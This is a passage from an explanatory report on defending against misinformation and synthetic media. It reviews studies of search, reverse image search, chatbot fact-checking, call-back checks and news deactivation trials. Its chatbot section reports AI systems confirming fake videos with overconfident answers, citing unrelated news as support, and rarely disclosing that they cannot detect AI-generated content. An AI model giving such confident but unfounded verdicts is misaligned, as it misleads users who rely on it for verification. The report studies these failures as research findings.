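Searching also corrected some mistaken beliefs, mainly by persuading people to believe true stories. The benefit was largest for true articles from low-quality sites, which people had more reason to doubt. In study 5, searching made people 23 points more likely to believe these articles. The effect was smaller or absent for true stories from mainstream outlets, partly because 65 to 80 percent of people believed them without searching.

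The effect on discernment was therefore mixed. Subtracting the false-article column from the true-article column gives a gain of 1.5 points in study 1 and 4.3 in study 5, but losses of 1.9 to 5.0 points in the other three. These differences are small, and Aslett and colleagues did not test them directly. Searching seems mostly to have made people more likely to rate an article as true, whether or not it was.

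Whether such a bias does harm depends on what people look up. Suppose the effects in study 1 applied to 100 articles, 95 of them true. Searching for all of them would add about seven correct beliefs and 0.3 false ones. If people instead searched only for stories they doubted, and half of those were false, 100 searches would add about 3.6 correct beliefs and 2.9 false ones. Aslett and colleagues give the false beliefs more weight because advice to search is usually meant to reduce belief in misinformation.

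The experiments have several weaknesses:

- Studies 2 to 4 had no group that judged the articles twice without searching, so some people may have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again.
- In study 5, 62 percent of the people assigned to search dropped out, compared with 20 percent of the others, probably because the software was awkward to use. The people who finished were similar in both groups on the characteristics that the researchers measured, but could have differed in other ways.
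- The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. Searching did less harm when they mostly agreed, and when the researchers kept only the clearer cases, the main result was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

The disagreement among fact-checkers matters for synthetic media because whether a video is fabricated usually has a definite answer, while an article may mislead only by what it leaves out. Searching might therefore do less harm with fabricated video, if someone has already found and published the answer.

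### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, which are search topics with little reliable material. A false story often makes a claim that mainstream outlets have not covered, in words they do not use. Low-quality sites copy the story from one another, and some publishers repeat a distinctive phrase and encourage readers to search for it. Someone who searches for that phrase finds several pages that appear to confirm the story independently.

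In Study 5, participants installed a browser extension that saved their Google searches and the top ten results. The researchers rated the sites using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites from 0 to 100 and treat those below 60 as unreliable. At least one unreliable site appeared for 38 percent of people who searched for a false article, compared with 15 percent of those who searched for a true one.

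The results depended heavily on the wording of the search. About 9 percent of the searches consisted of the false article's headline or web address, and 77 percent of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of the other searches. Part of that gap arose because Google returned the original article itself. With that article excluded, the figures were 57 and 18 percent.

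One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches that included this phrase, 63 percent returned an unreliable site. Searches that used "famine" without "engineered" in front of it returned no unreliable sites.

Avoiding copied headlines would help somewhat. Few people searched with a copied headline, so those searches made up only about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site. If they had returned unreliable sites as rarely as other searches did, the share of searches with an unreliable result would have fallen from about 26 percent to 21 percent.

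People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were, on average, about as likely to believe it as people who hadn't searched. A reliable site can appear in the results without addressing the claim, and NewsGuard's scores apply to whole sites, not individual pages.

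These comparisons are not randomized, because people's own searches determined what they saw. Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, looked more closely at the same logs. People who correctly rejected a false article searched slightly more often (1.8 times on average, versus 1.5), used fewer words from the headline, and saw results from better-rated sites. Better searching may have led them to the right answer, but people who already doubted a story may have searched differently, for instance by looking for a debunking.

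### Untrained searching and lateral reading

Supporters of lateral reading can reply that these experiments did not test it. The fact-checkers Wineburg and McGrew observed usually began by looking up the organization behind a page, whereas Aslett and colleagues told participants to look for evidence about an article's central claim. The difference matters in a data void because an outlet that has published false stories for years has usually attracted some outside criticism, even if nobody has yet examined its latest article.

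Searching for the source can also fail if the reader lacks skill. One historian in the study by Wineburg and McGrew tried to investigate minimumwage.com by typing "minimum wage.com" into Google, and got a full page of results from the organization itself. She then added "conservative", got nothing more useful, and went back to reading the original site.

The reply is only partly convincing, because Aslett and colleagues did more than tell participants to search. They told them to find evidence from someone other than the article's author, to use keywords or go to a source they trusted, and to rely on the best evidence available. Participants also had to paste in a link and say whether they trusted it. But the researchers didn't teach them to investigate the publisher or compare the search results before clicking, and gave them no practice. They also told people who couldn't find a trusted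 source to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust", which may have done harm.

In a further experiment, Aslett and colleagues changed the instructions and found similar effects, so the original wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also found that people who searched without encouragement were more likely to believe false articles. This comparison is weak because people who choose to look up a story may already be inclined to believe it.

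The experiments are therefore good evidence about the advice most people get, but poor evidence against trained lateral reading. Someone who reads "check other sources" in a list of tips is closer to these participants than to a student who has had five hours of lessons. Short search tips have not yet proved to be a remedy. When Elsweiler and colleagues gave 200 Americans new false articles to look up, with one of four search tips or none, the tips did not significantly improve the quality of the search results.

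The most promising tip was to read all the search results before writing a query, which resembles click restraint. Of the people who got it, 78 percent identified their article as false, compared with 60 percent of those who got no tip. But each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers had not planned to test this difference, so the result only justifies a larger study.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary both training and searching. Half of the participants would practice lateral reading for several hours, and the other half would spend the same amount of time learning something else. Within each half, a random group would search before judging new articles, and the rest would not search. If the reply is right, searching would reduce belief in false articles among trained people and increase it among untrained ones. If training lowered belief in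 the articles even among people who didn't search, it would have made them more skeptical in general.

Some of the articles would have to be true, so that the researchers could measure discernment, and the software would have to log every search. Study 1 needed more than 2,000 judgments to detect an effect of about six points, so this more complicated design would need several thousand participants. A second round some months later, in which people could search but nobody suggested it, would show whether the habit had lasted.

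Such an experiment should also include new video clips from anonymous accounts, because these lack much of what lateral reading depends on. Investigating the source turns up little if the account is a day old. A clip has no headline to copy, which might help people avoid searching with a misleading phrase, but many will search with the words of its caption instead. In the first hours, the results may be mostly copies of the same clip. People who had learned from the Fukushima photograph would treat the clip as unverified at that point. Those who took the copies as confirmation would make the same mistake as the participants who found more stories about an engineered famine.

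## Checking images and video against other sources

Evidence from outside a picture or clip doesn't get weaker as fakes become more realistic. A better video generator can make a fake of a damaged tower more convincing, but people can still photograph the real tower. The main difficulty is time. A newly generated scene has no original to find, and in the first hours after an event there may be too little reliable coverage to confirm or contradict it. In most tests so far, two common ways of checking, reverse image search and asking an AI chatbot, have depended heavily on someone else having already debunked the fake.

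### What there is to find

A person checking a clip can look up the file's history (who published it first, when, and as what) and whether the event it seems to show happened.

Neither depends on how the clip looks, which people often misjudge. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) found in *DF26* that people caught only 52.6 percent of synthetic clips of someone speaking. Reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) mistook real crisis footage for AI-generated video 22.8 percent of the time.

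Looking up a file's history works best on old footage with a new caption. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by ASL19, an organization that works on access to information in Iran, describes a video that circulated during the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Accounts that support the Islamic Republic presented it as Iranian strikes destroying parts of Israel, but it showed an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza. Anyone who found a copy from before the war would have known the caption was false.

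A search for a newly generated scene returns nothing, or only copies that other people have posted since. Real footage that a witness uploaded ten minutes ago would give the same result, so the search doesn't distinguish between them.

The remaining check is whether the event happened. The strongest evidence that it didn't is a source that contradicts the clip. If the clip shows a tower collapsing, for example, a news agency's photograph of the tower intact the next morning would outweigh any number of copies of the clip. A lack of coverage is weaker evidence, especially in the first hours.

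Even later, a search can miss coverage that exists. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test of chatbots on real press photographs by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. The picture had appeared widely in the press.

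### Reverse image search

Reverse image search uses a picture as the query instead of words. The tool turns the picture's colors, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches. To check a video this way, a person takes screenshots of a few distinctive frames and searches for each one.

In *From Verification to Amplification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited Google's reverse image search. They used 95 misleading images that 11 American fact-checking sites had debunked in August and September 2024. Starting the day after each fact-check appeared, they searched for the image on seven days over about two weeks, using logged-out machines in three parts of the United States. Google sorts the results into "Visual Matches", which look similar, and "Exact Matches", which are identical or nearly identical. They collected 34,486 top results and classified the linked pages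 by hand.

| What the result did | Visual Matches | Exact Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the falsehood | 7.7% | 27.7% |
| Repeated the falsehood | 10.9% | 37.2% |
| Gave other relevant information | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Was irrelevant | 78.9% | 32.1% |

Exact Matches is the better page to open. On average, about three of its first ten results debunked the image and nearly four repeated the falsehood. Debunkings were more common than repeats only in the top position (41.7 versus 37.1 percent). Reading down the list for a fact-check or an older date therefore works better than counting the pages for and against a claim, which will often give the wrong answer. Professional fact-checkers do the same with ordinary searches, a habit called click restraint.

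Results for individual images often differed widely from the averages. Searches for some falsehoods returned mostly debunkings, while searches for others returned mostly pages repeating the claim. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between images, rather than between searches for the same image, accounted for about 83 percent of the remaining variation in the quality of Exact Matches pages.

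AI-generated images got better results than real photographs placed out of context. Lin and colleagues scored each Exact Matches page from −10, when every result repeated the falsehood, to 10, when every result debunked it. AI-generated images averaged 2.2 and out-of-context photographs −1.8. This seems to contradict the idea that old footage is easier to check than a newly generated scene, but there are several reasons not to read much into it:

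- The reported averages imply that only about six of the 95 images were AI-generated. The difference was statistically significant for Visual Matches but not for Exact Matches.
- As the researchers note, AI images of that period often had a surreal or polished look that made them easier to identify, and fact-checkers were watching for them.
- A result counted as relevant only if it discussed the same issue as the fact-check. An old news story that ran the photograph with its true caption could therefore score zero, although it is just what a person checking the photograph would want to find.

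A bigger limit is that every image had been debunked before the first search. The audit did not test searches made while a fake is spreading and no fact-check exists, when the results must contain fewer debunkings. The researchers also discarded low-resolution images, such as screenshots from misleading videos, so the findings may not apply to video frames.

Once a fact-check exists, waiting longer improves the results only slightly. Their quality peaked about 7 to 10 days after the fact-check appeared and then declined. For Exact Matches, the modeled improvement from the first day to the peak was about 0.8 points on the 20-point range, while the typical spread between images was about 5 points.

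### Asking a chatbot about a file

Many people now skip the search and ask a chatbot whether a clip is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, report a test by NewsGuard, which rates news sites. NewsGuard used OpenAI's Sora to make 20 videos illustrating claims known to be false, and removed the watermarks with a free tool. It asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. xAI's Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5 percent and Google's Gemini in 78 percent.

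NewsGuard counted refusals as failures, which is reasonable for users who want an answer but makes the chatbots seem more misleading than they were. The test also included no real videos, so it measured only how many fakes the chatbots caught. The results are from January 2026. The Decoder, an AI news site, presumed that the models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, all of which have successors.

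The chatbots also gave overconfident answers. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5 percent of its answers. When asked about a fake video of a US immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it.

In the Tow Center's test, chatbots made the opposite error, and all seven labeled at least one real photograph AI-generated. The Tow Center asked them where, when and by whom each of ten photographs of news events was taken, and only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. CJR traces many of the errors to how the chatbots searched. They mostly wrote a description of the picture and searched for that, but one description can fit many pictures. One chatbot mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco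 for one shelled in Ukraine, because both had partly collapsed ceilings. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search and did best, but it still identified only slightly more than a quarter of the photographs. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

Breaking news is harder still to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* covers the first days of the June 2025 war, when an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport got 6.8 million views on X. Grok replied 312 times to users who asked about the video. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, its answers varied, sometimes within the same minute, and 31 percent of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note, which debunked the video, within about a minute of its appearance.

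Accurate news can even make a chatbot's answer worse. When users asked about another AI-generated clip, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited real CBS News, Newsweek and CNN reports of strikes as reasons to think the clip was authentic, although the reports were not about the clip.

Grok made similar mistakes in the 2026 war. ASL19 found that it misidentified real footage of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as footage from Pakistan in 2014. Grok also said an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain was real when asked in English, and linked the same video to Gaza when asked in Arabic. ASL19 collected examples of errors, so its review can't show how often Grok was right.

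Full Fact's trial has the same limit but shows how answers change over time. From February 2026, its staff questioned ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check and again afterward. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months but did not report how many answers were right. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself once the fact-check was out. In another case, two Gemini models kept treating an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission.

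OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface that differs from the product most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, and Google added that the models were out of date. Google also said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact's articles were already available by then, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have done on the first day.

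### Asking about the claim instead

Chatbots do much better when someone asks about a claim in words. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test with NewsGuard in July 2026. The testers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They also left a false story wholly unchallenged less often than the search engines did. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

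One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot rejected the premise. They only needed to find reports about the monastery, not work out where a picture came from.

The difference between checking claims and checking files explains only part of the gap between this test and NewsGuard's Sora test. The models were six months newer, the scoring differed, and NewsGuard's own researchers had fact-checked all 15 stories. But the Sora videos also illustrated claims that NewsGuard had already identified as false, so a chatbot that checked the claim could have avoided many of the errors. Chomnalez and Marchl noticed that when a video still had its watermark, the chatbots seemed to search more thoroughly for fact-checks of the claim behind it.

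A person can often get a better answer by turning what a clip shows into a specific question. "Did an airline remove a passenger for wearing this hat?" is easier to check than "is this real?" This works when the fake shows something that never happened. If the event is real and only the clip is fake, the question has to be about the particular thing on screen. For example, Tel Aviv may really have been hit, so the question to check is whether the building in the clip collapsed.

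Most people who ask chatbots to check something ask about claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether a post was true or correct. Of the requests that got an answer, about 90 percent concerned a factual claim and only 5 percent the authenticity of an image or video. They also cite an earlier comparison on 188 posts, in which Grok's verdicts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time, so on contested posts Grok agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

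Of the doubted posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. If that is roughly right, people who check whatever seems doubtful need a method that can confirm real content as well as expose fakes, and tests that use only fakes omit about half of what they would check.

### Newer models

Recent models are better at searching for evidence about an image. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,527 images without captions or claims and asked whether the situation shown was factually supported. How the image was made did not matter, so an AI-generated picture of a real event counted as supported. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites, so this test comes closest of these to the conditions before anyone has published a debunking. The models judged the images first by looking alone, then with tools for web search, reverse image search and reading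 pages. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy rates for supported and unsupported images, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Accuracy, looking only | Accuracy with search tools | Right with sufficient evidence, using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 65.7% (before training) | 79.1% | 52.3% |

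Searching improved verdicts only modestly, but it greatly improved the reasons given for them. Without tools, GPT-5.5 gave sufficient grounds for a correct verdict on only 3.7 percent of the images. Users can follow up on evidence, but they can only trust or distrust a verdict that comes without it. Removing web search from the trained Qwen model lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing image retrieval lowered it by 4.5 points.

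Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all of the answers behind these figures, including its own. Many of the false images were made for the test and showed altered versions of documented events, so reliable sources about the real events already existed, which isn't true an hour after an attack. Video may also be harder to check than images. In *VideoGAIA* (2026), a test of general questions that require both watching a video and searching the web, no model reached 60 percent.

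The accuracy is still good enough to help someone who checks only doubtful images. With tools, GPT-5.5 rejected 72 percent of the false images and 16 percent of the true ones. If half of the images a person checks are false, about 82 percent of its rejections will be right. If the same person checked a whole feed in which only 5 percent of the images were false, only about 19 percent of its rejections would be right.

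Software has also improved at inspecting images, which is a different task from checking them against other sources. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly classified about 92.8 percent of face portraits, compared with 88.5 percent for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also mislabeled 22.7 percent of the real photographs as AI. All the AI portraits came from generators of July 2025.

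Specialized detectors can score higher on video. In *WeVisForensics*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) built one that uses separate programs to check a clip's appearance, physics, plausibility, on-screen text and sound, and it averaged 95.2 percent accuracy across their benchmarks. Yet Shykula and colleagues found that leading deepfake detectors did little better than chance on their new clips, so a high score on one set of clips doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Detectors also test only whether AI made a clip, so they can't reveal that real footage has a false caption.

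Even with better tools, people have to notice when an answer is wrong. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about short videos. Some had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave false answers in the third. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20 percent, about 30 points below that of people with no assistant. Their confidence hardly changed. Accuracy fell by only 5 to 9 points among those who had watched it.

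The questions concerned what the videos contained, not whether they were authentic. But a person asking whether a clip is fake is much like the people who hadn't watched, because they can't see the answer for themselves. Opening the sources a chatbot cites is the nearest equivalent to watching. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute's MediaWise project told ASL19 that people should ask narrow questions, such as what text or landmarks are visible, and avoid "Is this real?" The chatbot then supplies clues for a search, and the person still checks them.

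### One clip after an hour, a day and a week

The fake video of the damaged PIF Tower in Riyadh shows how the usefulness of the same routine depends on when someone does it. Suppose someone thinks the clip is as likely to be real as fake, then searches and finds no reliable coverage of the damage. How far this should lower their estimate depends on the chance, *a*, that such coverage would have appeared by the time of the search if the damage were real. If a fake never gets reliable coverage, the probability that the clip is real falls from 50 percent to (1 − *a*) / (2 − *a*).

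The values of *a* below are invented, on the assumption that news organizations would quickly cover damage to a famous skyscraper but might never report a broken shopfront in a small town.

| Time since the clip appeared | *a*, skyscraper | Chance the clip is real | *a*, shopfront | Chance the clip is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10% | 47% | 5% | 49% |
| One day | 80% | 17% | 30% | 41% |
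| One week | 97% | 3% | 40% | 38% |

After an hour, a reverse image search on a few frames could show that the footage was older than the attack. If it returned only recent copies, the viewer would learn almost nothing. News reports would confirm that the Houthis had attacked Riyadh, and the viewer might be tempted to treat this as support for the clip, as Grok did with the Tel Aviv footage. A chatbot would be relying on the same reports. The right verdict at this point is "unknown", and it is more useful not to share the clip yet.

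After a day, the viewer could look for photographs of the tower taken since the attack and for reports that name the buildings hit. Asking a chatbot "was the PIF Tower damaged?" would be more useful than uploading the clip. No fact-check would have been published yet, so the viewer would have to compare the clip with the coverage themselves. The tower is so prominent that the lack of any footage from established outlets would by then be good evidence against the clip.

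After a week, searching for the tower's name or for a frame from the clip should lead to the fact-check, though it may appear among copies that repeat the false claim. Checking is easy and reliable by then, but most of the sharing is over because posts spread fastest in their first hours. Checking other sources therefore protects other people mainly when the viewer also waits before sharing, and it protects the viewer's own beliefs only if they return to a clip they hadn't made up their mind about.

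Waiting hardly helps with the shopfront, because fact-checkers may never look at a local fake and other footage of the scene may never appear. The viewer may have to stay undecided unless they know somebody nearby who can go and look.

### Calling back

Asking somebody who knows is also the defense against voice-clone calls, in which a caller uses AI to imitate a relative or colleague and asks for money. The person who gets the call hangs up and rings the relative or colleague on a number they already had. Like a search for outside evidence, this check doesn't depend on how good the imitation is.

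The timing problem affects this check much less, because the one person who knows the truth can usually answer within minutes. The check depends on using a separate channel, because a number the caller supplies may lead back to the fraudster, and callers can fake the number shown on the screen.

None of the experiments on searching, chatbots or lateral reading tested calling back, so the argument for it rests on how it works. Its weakest point is probably whether people hang up. A fraudster can say that the phone is broken, the matter is secret or there is no time. A fixed rule, such as always calling back when anyone asks for money or a password by phone, should help because it doesn't require the person to feel suspicious. A relative's failure to answer is weak evidence either way, like missing news coverage in the first hour, and the next step is to call someone else who would know.

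A trial could recruit families who agree to receive simulated calls over the following months. Half would set up a call-back rule, and half would get only a general warning about cloned voices. Researchers would then place calls in a relative's cloned voice and record who hung up and rang back before agreeing to pay. Some calls should come from the real relative, to measure how much delay and annoyance the rule adds to genuine requests.

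## Seeing less news and less social media

People who see less news and social media have fewer clips to judge, so they face the hardest parts of pausing and checking less often. In trials on WhatsApp, people who cut back saw fewer false rumors but also less real news, and on average they became no better at telling the two apart. Dropping only unreliable sources should make people miss less real news, but these trials didn't test that.

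### Four ways of cutting back

People often lump together four practices that protect in different ways.

- **Avoiding news** means seeing fewer reports of any kind, wherever they appear. It removes fakes that arrive as news, but not those that arrive as entertainment or in messages from friends.
- **Leaving a platform for a time** removes everything on it, including repeat showings of the same clip, which can make a claim seem truer. It also removes the share button and the likes, so there is less pressure to react.
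- **Dropping particular sources**, by muting or unfollowing them, removes whatever fakes those sources would have supplied and leaves the rest of the feed alone.
- **Critical ignoring** means deciding quickly that something doesn't deserve attention. The person may still see a second or two of a fake, but doesn't dwell on it, search for it or answer it.

Forty-two percent of respondents to the survey behind the latest *Digital News Report* said they sometimes or often actively avoid the news, up from 29 percent in 2017, according to Richter's *Bad News Overload?* (2026). YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the report (Reuters Institute, 2026). Richter attributes the rise to the strain of constant bad news, so for most of these people any protection from fakes would be a side effect.

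Avoiding news may not offer much protection, because people who avoid news sites often keep scrolling through social media. The Reuters Institute found that social media and video networks are now the most widely used way of getting news, ahead of television and news organizations' own sites and apps. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that 69 percent of people watch news-related videos on these networks, while only 23 percent watch video on publishers' websites. Someone who stops opening news sites but stays on a video app still sees the feed where fakes are likely to appear, without the reports that could contradict them.

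### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

The largest trial of leaving a platform is reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). Academics and Meta researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the United States who spent more than 15 minutes a day on their platform. They paid a random 27 percent of them $150 each to stay off it for the six weeks before election day, and the others $25 each to stay off for one week. Most people complied. Over the five weeks when only the first group was supposed to be off, 15 to 20 percent of that group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90 percent of the others.

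After the election, participants had to tell recent news events from invented ones. In separate questions, they had to tell true statements from misinformation circulating at the time, on subjects such as COVID-19 and fraudulent ballots.

Leaving Facebook lowered scores on recent events by 0.098 standard deviations. It raised scores on misinformation by 0.042, but that gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. College graduates outscored other people by 0.54 standard deviations on recent events and 0.57 on misinformation, so the loss was about 18 percent of the education gap and the possible gain about 7 percent.

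The answers to individual questions are more encouraging. People who had left Facebook were less likely to believe three false claims, including the one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but no less likely to believe the true statements in the same set. But they were also less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on overall knowledge.

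Allcott and another team had run a smaller Facebook trial, with 2,897 participants, before the 2018 US midterm elections and published it in 2020. News knowledge fell by a similar amount. Neither trial's main outcomes included the number of false posts people saw, so both are evidence about knowledge and belief but not direct evidence about exposure.

People who left Facebook shifted more time to other social apps than to news apps. The comparison group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. Those who left spent about 8 extra minutes a day on other social apps, such as YouTube and Snapchat, 2 on Instagram and only 1 on news apps. They also reported getting political information slightly less often overall, including from television and online news. In 2026, someone who gave up Facebook and spent the time on short videos might see more synthetic clips.

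Leaving Facebook made people take part in politics less, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. Posting less also gave them fewer chances to pass on a fake.

After the payments stopped, people who had left Facebook still spent 23 percent less time there than the comparison group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15 percent less. The difference was still visible at the end of December, almost two months later. However, the participants were unusually willing to deactivate their accounts. Of the 673,388 Facebook users who clicked on the invitation, only about 8 percent agreed to take part and to deactivate for the money.

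### WhatsApp without pictures or video

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, by Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, came closer to testing a defense against synthetic media, because it cut out images, video and audio but left text alone. According to the researchers' own summary on VoxDev, *Reducing Exposure To Misinformation*, more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil took part in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. A random group turned off automatic downloads for three weeks, so pictures and videos would open only if they tapped on them. The researchers told them not to tap and monitored whether they complied.

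Turning off automatic downloads is a form of deliberate friction that anyone can adopt in a minute. But without payment and monitoring, many people would presumably tap on whatever made them curious.

A few days after the election, participants saw eight headlines, four true and four false. They said whether they had come across each one before and whether they thought it was true. People who had gone without media recalled fewer of the false rumors, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also recalled fewer of the true stories, but that drop was much smaller. One likely reason is that rumors on WhatsApp travel mostly as pictures, video and audio, while real news also reaches people in other ways.

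Recall is an imperfect measure of exposure because people forget what they have seen, and those who know they have been avoiding media may assume they missed things. But that assumption would lower their recall of true and false stories alike, so it doesn't easily explain why recall of false stories fell more.

Seeing fewer rumors did not change how accurately people judged them, on average. VoxDev notes that the 2018 Facebook trial also found no change in belief in false news. Cutting back can still help, because people cannot believe or act on a rumor they have not seen. The survey did not capture this benefit because it showed everyone every headline. People who had never seen a rumor before judged it about as accurately as people who might have seen it on WhatsApp.

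The result counts against the idea that avoiding repetition makes people harder to fool. If seeing a rumor several times on WhatsApp had made it much more convincing, the people who were spared the repetition should have believed it less when they finally read it. Ventura and Tucker (2025) acknowledge in *Deactivation Experiments* that the study had limited statistical power, so it could have missed a modest effect.

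The effect also varied with how much political content people received on WhatsApp. Those who received it several times a day became better at identifying false rumors, while those who rarely received any became significantly worse. Perhaps the second group had been seeing few rumors anyway and missed some useful news. This needs confirmation, because the study had only about 700 participants, divided into smaller groups, but it suggests that cutting back most helps people who see the most rumors.

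A larger follow-up in Brazil, India and South Africa fits the same pattern. For *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, researchers paid people either to avoid multimedia on WhatsApp or to limit their use of the app to 10 minutes a day for the four weeks before an election. Ventura and Tucker report a final sample of 2,220 people and date the elections to 2024. Participants saw less misinformation and kept up less with political news, but their judgments of accuracy did not change. They also felt better, especially if they spent more of their time offline. Feeling better may help people keep up the habit.

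None of these deactivation trials measured how much synthetic media participants saw, and all of them took place before the video generators of 2025 and 2026. The Brazilian result suggests that avoiding video would also mean avoiding many fakes.

### Adding reliable news instead

The opposite approach is to see more news from good sources. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. The accounts belonged to trusted, nonpartisan news organizations for a randomly chosen group and covered cooking, cinema or art for the rest.

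People who followed the news accounts gained 0.12 points more on a quiz about current affairs, a standardized effect of 0.07. They had heard of more true stories but not significantly more false ones. Belief accuracy, the study's measure of discernment, also improved, with a standardized effect of 0.06. These gains were small, though larger among people who did everything asked of them, and following two accounts takes very little effort.

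| Trial | False stories encountered | Knowledge of events | Telling true from false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook off, US, 2018 | Not a main outcome | Fell by about as much as in 2020 | No change in belief in false news |
| Facebook off, US, 2020 | Not a main outcome | Fell (0.098 SD) | Rose (0.042 SD), could be chance |
| WhatsApp media off, Brazil, 2022 | Fell (0.38 SD) | Fewer true stories recalled | No change on average |
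| WhatsApp limits, three countries, 2024 | Fell | Kept up less with political news | No change |
| News accounts followed, France and Germany | No significant change | Rose (0.07) | Rose (0.06) |

Two weeks of extra news improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by making them more likely to believe true stories. That is valuable when fakes make people doubt everything, but the extra news barely changed their belief in false stories.

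This complicates the usual warning that people who see little news lack the background to recognize a fake. Some evidence supports the warning. *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) used a panel survey in the same two countries and reinforced earlier findings that people who use more news know of more true and false stories and believe fewer of the false ones. But people who follow the news may differ in other ways that make them harder to fool.

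Background knowledge can also make a fake more believable, as news of the real attack on Riyadh probably did for the PIF Tower clip. More detailed knowledge, such as which buildings the attack had hit, would have helped. People get that detail more by following good coverage of a few subjects than by glancing at headlines about many.

People who take very short breaks from news may lose little background knowledge. Ventura and Tucker mention an experiment in which a paid "news vacation" changed how much news people consumed but not their political attitudes. Avoiding news for years could lead to a far greater loss than avoiding it for a week or two, and these trials are too short to measure that.

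### What a general cut removes

The value of seeing less news and social media depends on how much of what a person sees is false. Allcott and colleagues cite research showing that most political content on social media comes from major news outlets, and that only a small share of users see significant amounts of false content. A typical reader who cuts back overall would therefore mostly miss true items.

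In a hypothetical example, someone sees 1,000 news items a month, and 20 of them (2 percent) are false. That person could cut back by seeing half as much of everything, or by dropping a few sources that supply 100 of the items, including 14 of the 20 false ones.

| | True items seen | False items seen | True items lost per false one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 980 | 20 | |
| Half as much of everything | 490 | 10 | 49 |
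| A few bad sources dropped | 894 | 6 | 6 |

The general cut removes 49 true items for every false one and leaves the false share of what the person still sees at 2 percent. The selective cut removes more false items, with about an eighth as many true items lost for each, and lowers the false share to 0.7 percent.

A general cut is much more reasonable for somebody whose feed is full of rumors. If 400 of the 1,000 items were false, seeing half as much would remove only 1.5 true items for every false one. The heavy WhatsApp users in Brazil who became better at spotting rumors may have had feeds more like this.

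A person who sees less might also become easier to fool, and a short calculation shows how much easier they would have to become for the cut to backfire. The number of false beliefs a person picks up is roughly the number of fakes they see multiplied by *b*, their chance of believing each one. If they avoid a fraction *r* of the fakes, and their chance of believing the remaining ones rises to *b*′, they still pick up fewer false beliefs as long as:

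*b*′ < *b* / (1 − *r*)

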